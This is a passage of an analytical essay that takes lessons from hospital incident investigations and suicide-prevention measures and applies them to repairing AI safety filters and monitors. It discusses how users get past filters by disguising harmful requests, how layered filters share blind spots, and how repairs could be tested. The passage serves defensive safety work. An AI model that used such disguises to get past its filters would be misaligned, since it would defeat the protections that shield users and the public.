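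Other hospitals also chose few strong actions. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 studies containing 4,579 recommendations. Of those that fitted the hierarchy, 65 per cent were weak and 7 per cent strong. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents from 2022 and 2023, and rated 43 per cent of the recommendations weak, 51 per cent medium and 6 per cent strong.

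There is little evidence for Kellogg and colleagues' view that events recurred because the repairs were weak. Lea and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies reported recurrence comprehensively, and that the hierarchy has minimal empirical support in health care. A highly ranked action can also be wrong for the problem. For example, a connector that prevents one mix-up does not prevent a wrong dose.

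Better evidence comes from efforts to make hospital wards and buildings safer for suicidal patients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a checklist that staff use to find and remove hazards on mental health wards. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a study led by Vince Watts, put the suicide rate on those wards before the checklist at 4.2 per 100,000 admissions. *Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, a summary from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, put the rate afterwards at 0.74, about 82 per cent lower. VA Research Currents, the department's research newsletter, quotes an explanation that the checklist involves "hardwiring" changes into the architecture; staff don't have to remember changes of that kind.

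In June 2004, a hospital in Baden, Switzerland, added a missing barrier by fitting metal rails to its windows. *The “Suicide Guard Rail”* reports ten deaths from falls in the 9.5 years before and two in the 6.5 years after. The rate declined from 8.4 to 1.9 per 100,000 inpatient cases, which was statistically significant, but the difference just missed significance when the researchers allowed for days spent in hospital. With so few deaths, chance could explain part of the decline, especially if the hospital acted after an unusually bad period.

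These results support adding or rebuilding physical protections, but they don't show that this always works. *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions* notes that inpatient suicide rates in the UK have not changed since 2016, even though prevention has focused mainly on the physical environment. One possible reason is that hospitals had already made the most useful physical changes. The comparison with AI is even weaker, because people who write jailbreaks adapt to each new filter.

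### Remedies that could help in every category

Critics of category-specific remedies can point to several measures that would reduce harm whichever category applies, such as independent layers of protection. Hoffmann advises developers to assume that attackers will compromise part of an AI system and to avoid relying on any single input for important decisions. One layer can also compensate for another that is missing or has the wrong criteria.

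A second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same messages as the first. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful messages and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. But if half of each filter's misses come from a disguise that fools both, and the rest are independent, just over 5 per cent get through. Many AI filters are language models with similar training, so the second figure may be closer to what a company should expect.

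Slower release is another general remedy. If a company gives a new model to 1 per cent of its users first, any faulty safeguard affects fewer people. This works best for common faults. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000 conversations. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 300,000.

Clear responsibility helps because somebody has to notice a failed safeguard and have the power to repair it. IHI recommends giving each corrective action to one person with the necessary authority, because a committee dilutes accountability. It also recommends that only an organisation's top leaders decide whether to accept a risk, and that they record their reasons if they reject a proposed repair. This advice is only partly standard practice. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of hospital departments, found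 that 77 per cent of 206 corrective actions had a named person in charge but only 26 per cent had a deadline.

Better monitoring can reveal any kind of failure sooner, if someone acts on the alerts. A good complaints process can limit the damage when prevention fails. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that wrongly calculated the home care hours of more than 19 per cent of disabled people in a public programme. Many complained, but neither the agency nor the software company found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the algorithm. A person with the power to review complaints could have caught the error earlier, regardless of how it got past the original checks.

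The deeper objection is that repairing a safeguard can leave the organisation that weakened it unchanged. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, from a US government patient safety site, warns that labelling particular factors as causes may overemphasise individual "holes in the cheese" and obscure how the layers of protection relate. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally and colleagues, 2016) argues that searching for a single root cause produces a simple story that leaves out how several causes interacted. If a company's deadlines leave no time for testing, replacing one faulty filter will not prevent it from releasing another.

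Hoffmann's account of NarxCare shows how a safeguard can fail because of something outside it. This American software gives patients a risk score for opioid misuse, and its maker tells doctors to use the score to inform their decisions, not to automate them. Doctors are therefore supposed to catch bad scores. But many states require doctors to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can get the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences follow the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain cannot get medicine they need. Reminding doctors that they may overrule the software would not remove that fear.

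Hospital investigators often stop before they reach causes of this kind. *Suicide as an incident of severe patient harm*, a Swedish study, found that in 75 per cent of cases from 2017 to 2019 the proposed actions were limited to the most local level, such as staff discussions, lectures and new checklists. In the Australian investigations, Bowditch and colleagues found that nearly half of the contributing factors they coded concerned individual people. An AI company that investigates only the safeguard nearest the harm could make the same mistake.

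### What to repair first

The practical reply to these objections is that an engineer with a day to respond to an incident can't do much with advice to improve accountability or build more layers. The engineer needs to know which safeguard to change and how.

For example, a company finds 100 harmful conversations that its protections should have stopped. In 60 of them, the user made a plain request through a new app that had no filter. In another 25, the user disguised the request, and in the other 15, the filter read a plain request and allowed it. If the filter normally catches four out of five plain harmful requests, extending it to the app would have stopped about 48 conversations. A stricter threshold could have affected at most the other 40, and the filter would also have refused more harmless requests. The engineer can use these labels to decide what to fix first, which general advice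 to "use several layers" doesn't help with.

This argument only works if the labels are reliable, and checking them takes much less work than a mistaken repair. The engineer can check the logs to see whether the filter was running, then send it a plain version of each disguised request. If the logs are missing, a general measure such as pausing the feature is safer than guessing.

The general remedies are still useful after the first repair, because they address why nobody noticed that the app had no filter. A sensible sequence is to limit the immediate harm, work out whether the safeguard was missing, bypassed or miscalibrated, make the strongest practical repair, and then look for the same organisational weakness elsewhere. Hospitals' experience suggests that the last two steps are the easiest to neglect.

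### Follow-up data that would show a remedy worked

Companies usually announce a repair without later publishing evidence of its effect. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, distinguishes in its *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* between process measures, which confirm that somebody carried out an action, and outcome measures, which show whether it worked. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement gives the example of a change meant to make staff clean their hands more often. As a process measure, a hospital could observe 100 patient encounters over a week and expect staff to comply in 95 per cent of them. The outcome measure could be a 20 per cent fall in infections, which would take longer to measure but would matter more.

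AI repairs need different measures for each category.

| Repair | Evidence that it is in place | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a missing safeguard | The share of relevant traffic that passes through it | Fewer harmful cases per million on that route, with no rise on other routes |
| Strengthening a bypassed safeguard | The original bypass no longer works | Independent testers need much longer to find a new one |
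| Correcting a miscalibrated safeguard | Every product uses the new criteria | Fewer false negatives on new cases, without an unacceptable rise in false positives |

A count of incidents after a repair can mislead. If a company had been having four similar incidents a year, independently and at a steady rate, then even after a useless repair it would have about a 14 per cent chance of six months without one and about a 2 per cent chance of a full year. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of health care risk managers, recommends audits to confirm that people have kept to a corrective action for 12 to 18 months. AI products change faster than hospital wards, so a company would need to repeat its tests after each new model or major update as well.

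A company that improves its detection may record more incidents while having fewer. Lea and colleagues warn that recurrence is a poor measure of success where reporting is unreliable. Managers' opinions are no substitute. In one study that Lea and colleagues reviewed, local managers rated 84 per cent of the actions as having made things better or much better, but they may have been judging their own work. A company could instead plant known test cases in its traffic and measure what share its safeguards catch before and after the repair.

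AI developers could also test the link between category and remedy. Unlike hospitals, which can't repeat an operation with a different safeguard, developers can rerun many AI incidents in a simulation, as Anthropic did with parts of its agents' transcripts. Researchers could recreate 30 incidents from each category and try all three repairs on every one, running each of the 270 combinations several times because models behave differently each time. They would also need to count how many harmless tasks each repair blocked. The categories would be a good guide to what to fix if the matching repairs were clearly better, but would matter much less if an independent monitor did just as well in all three.
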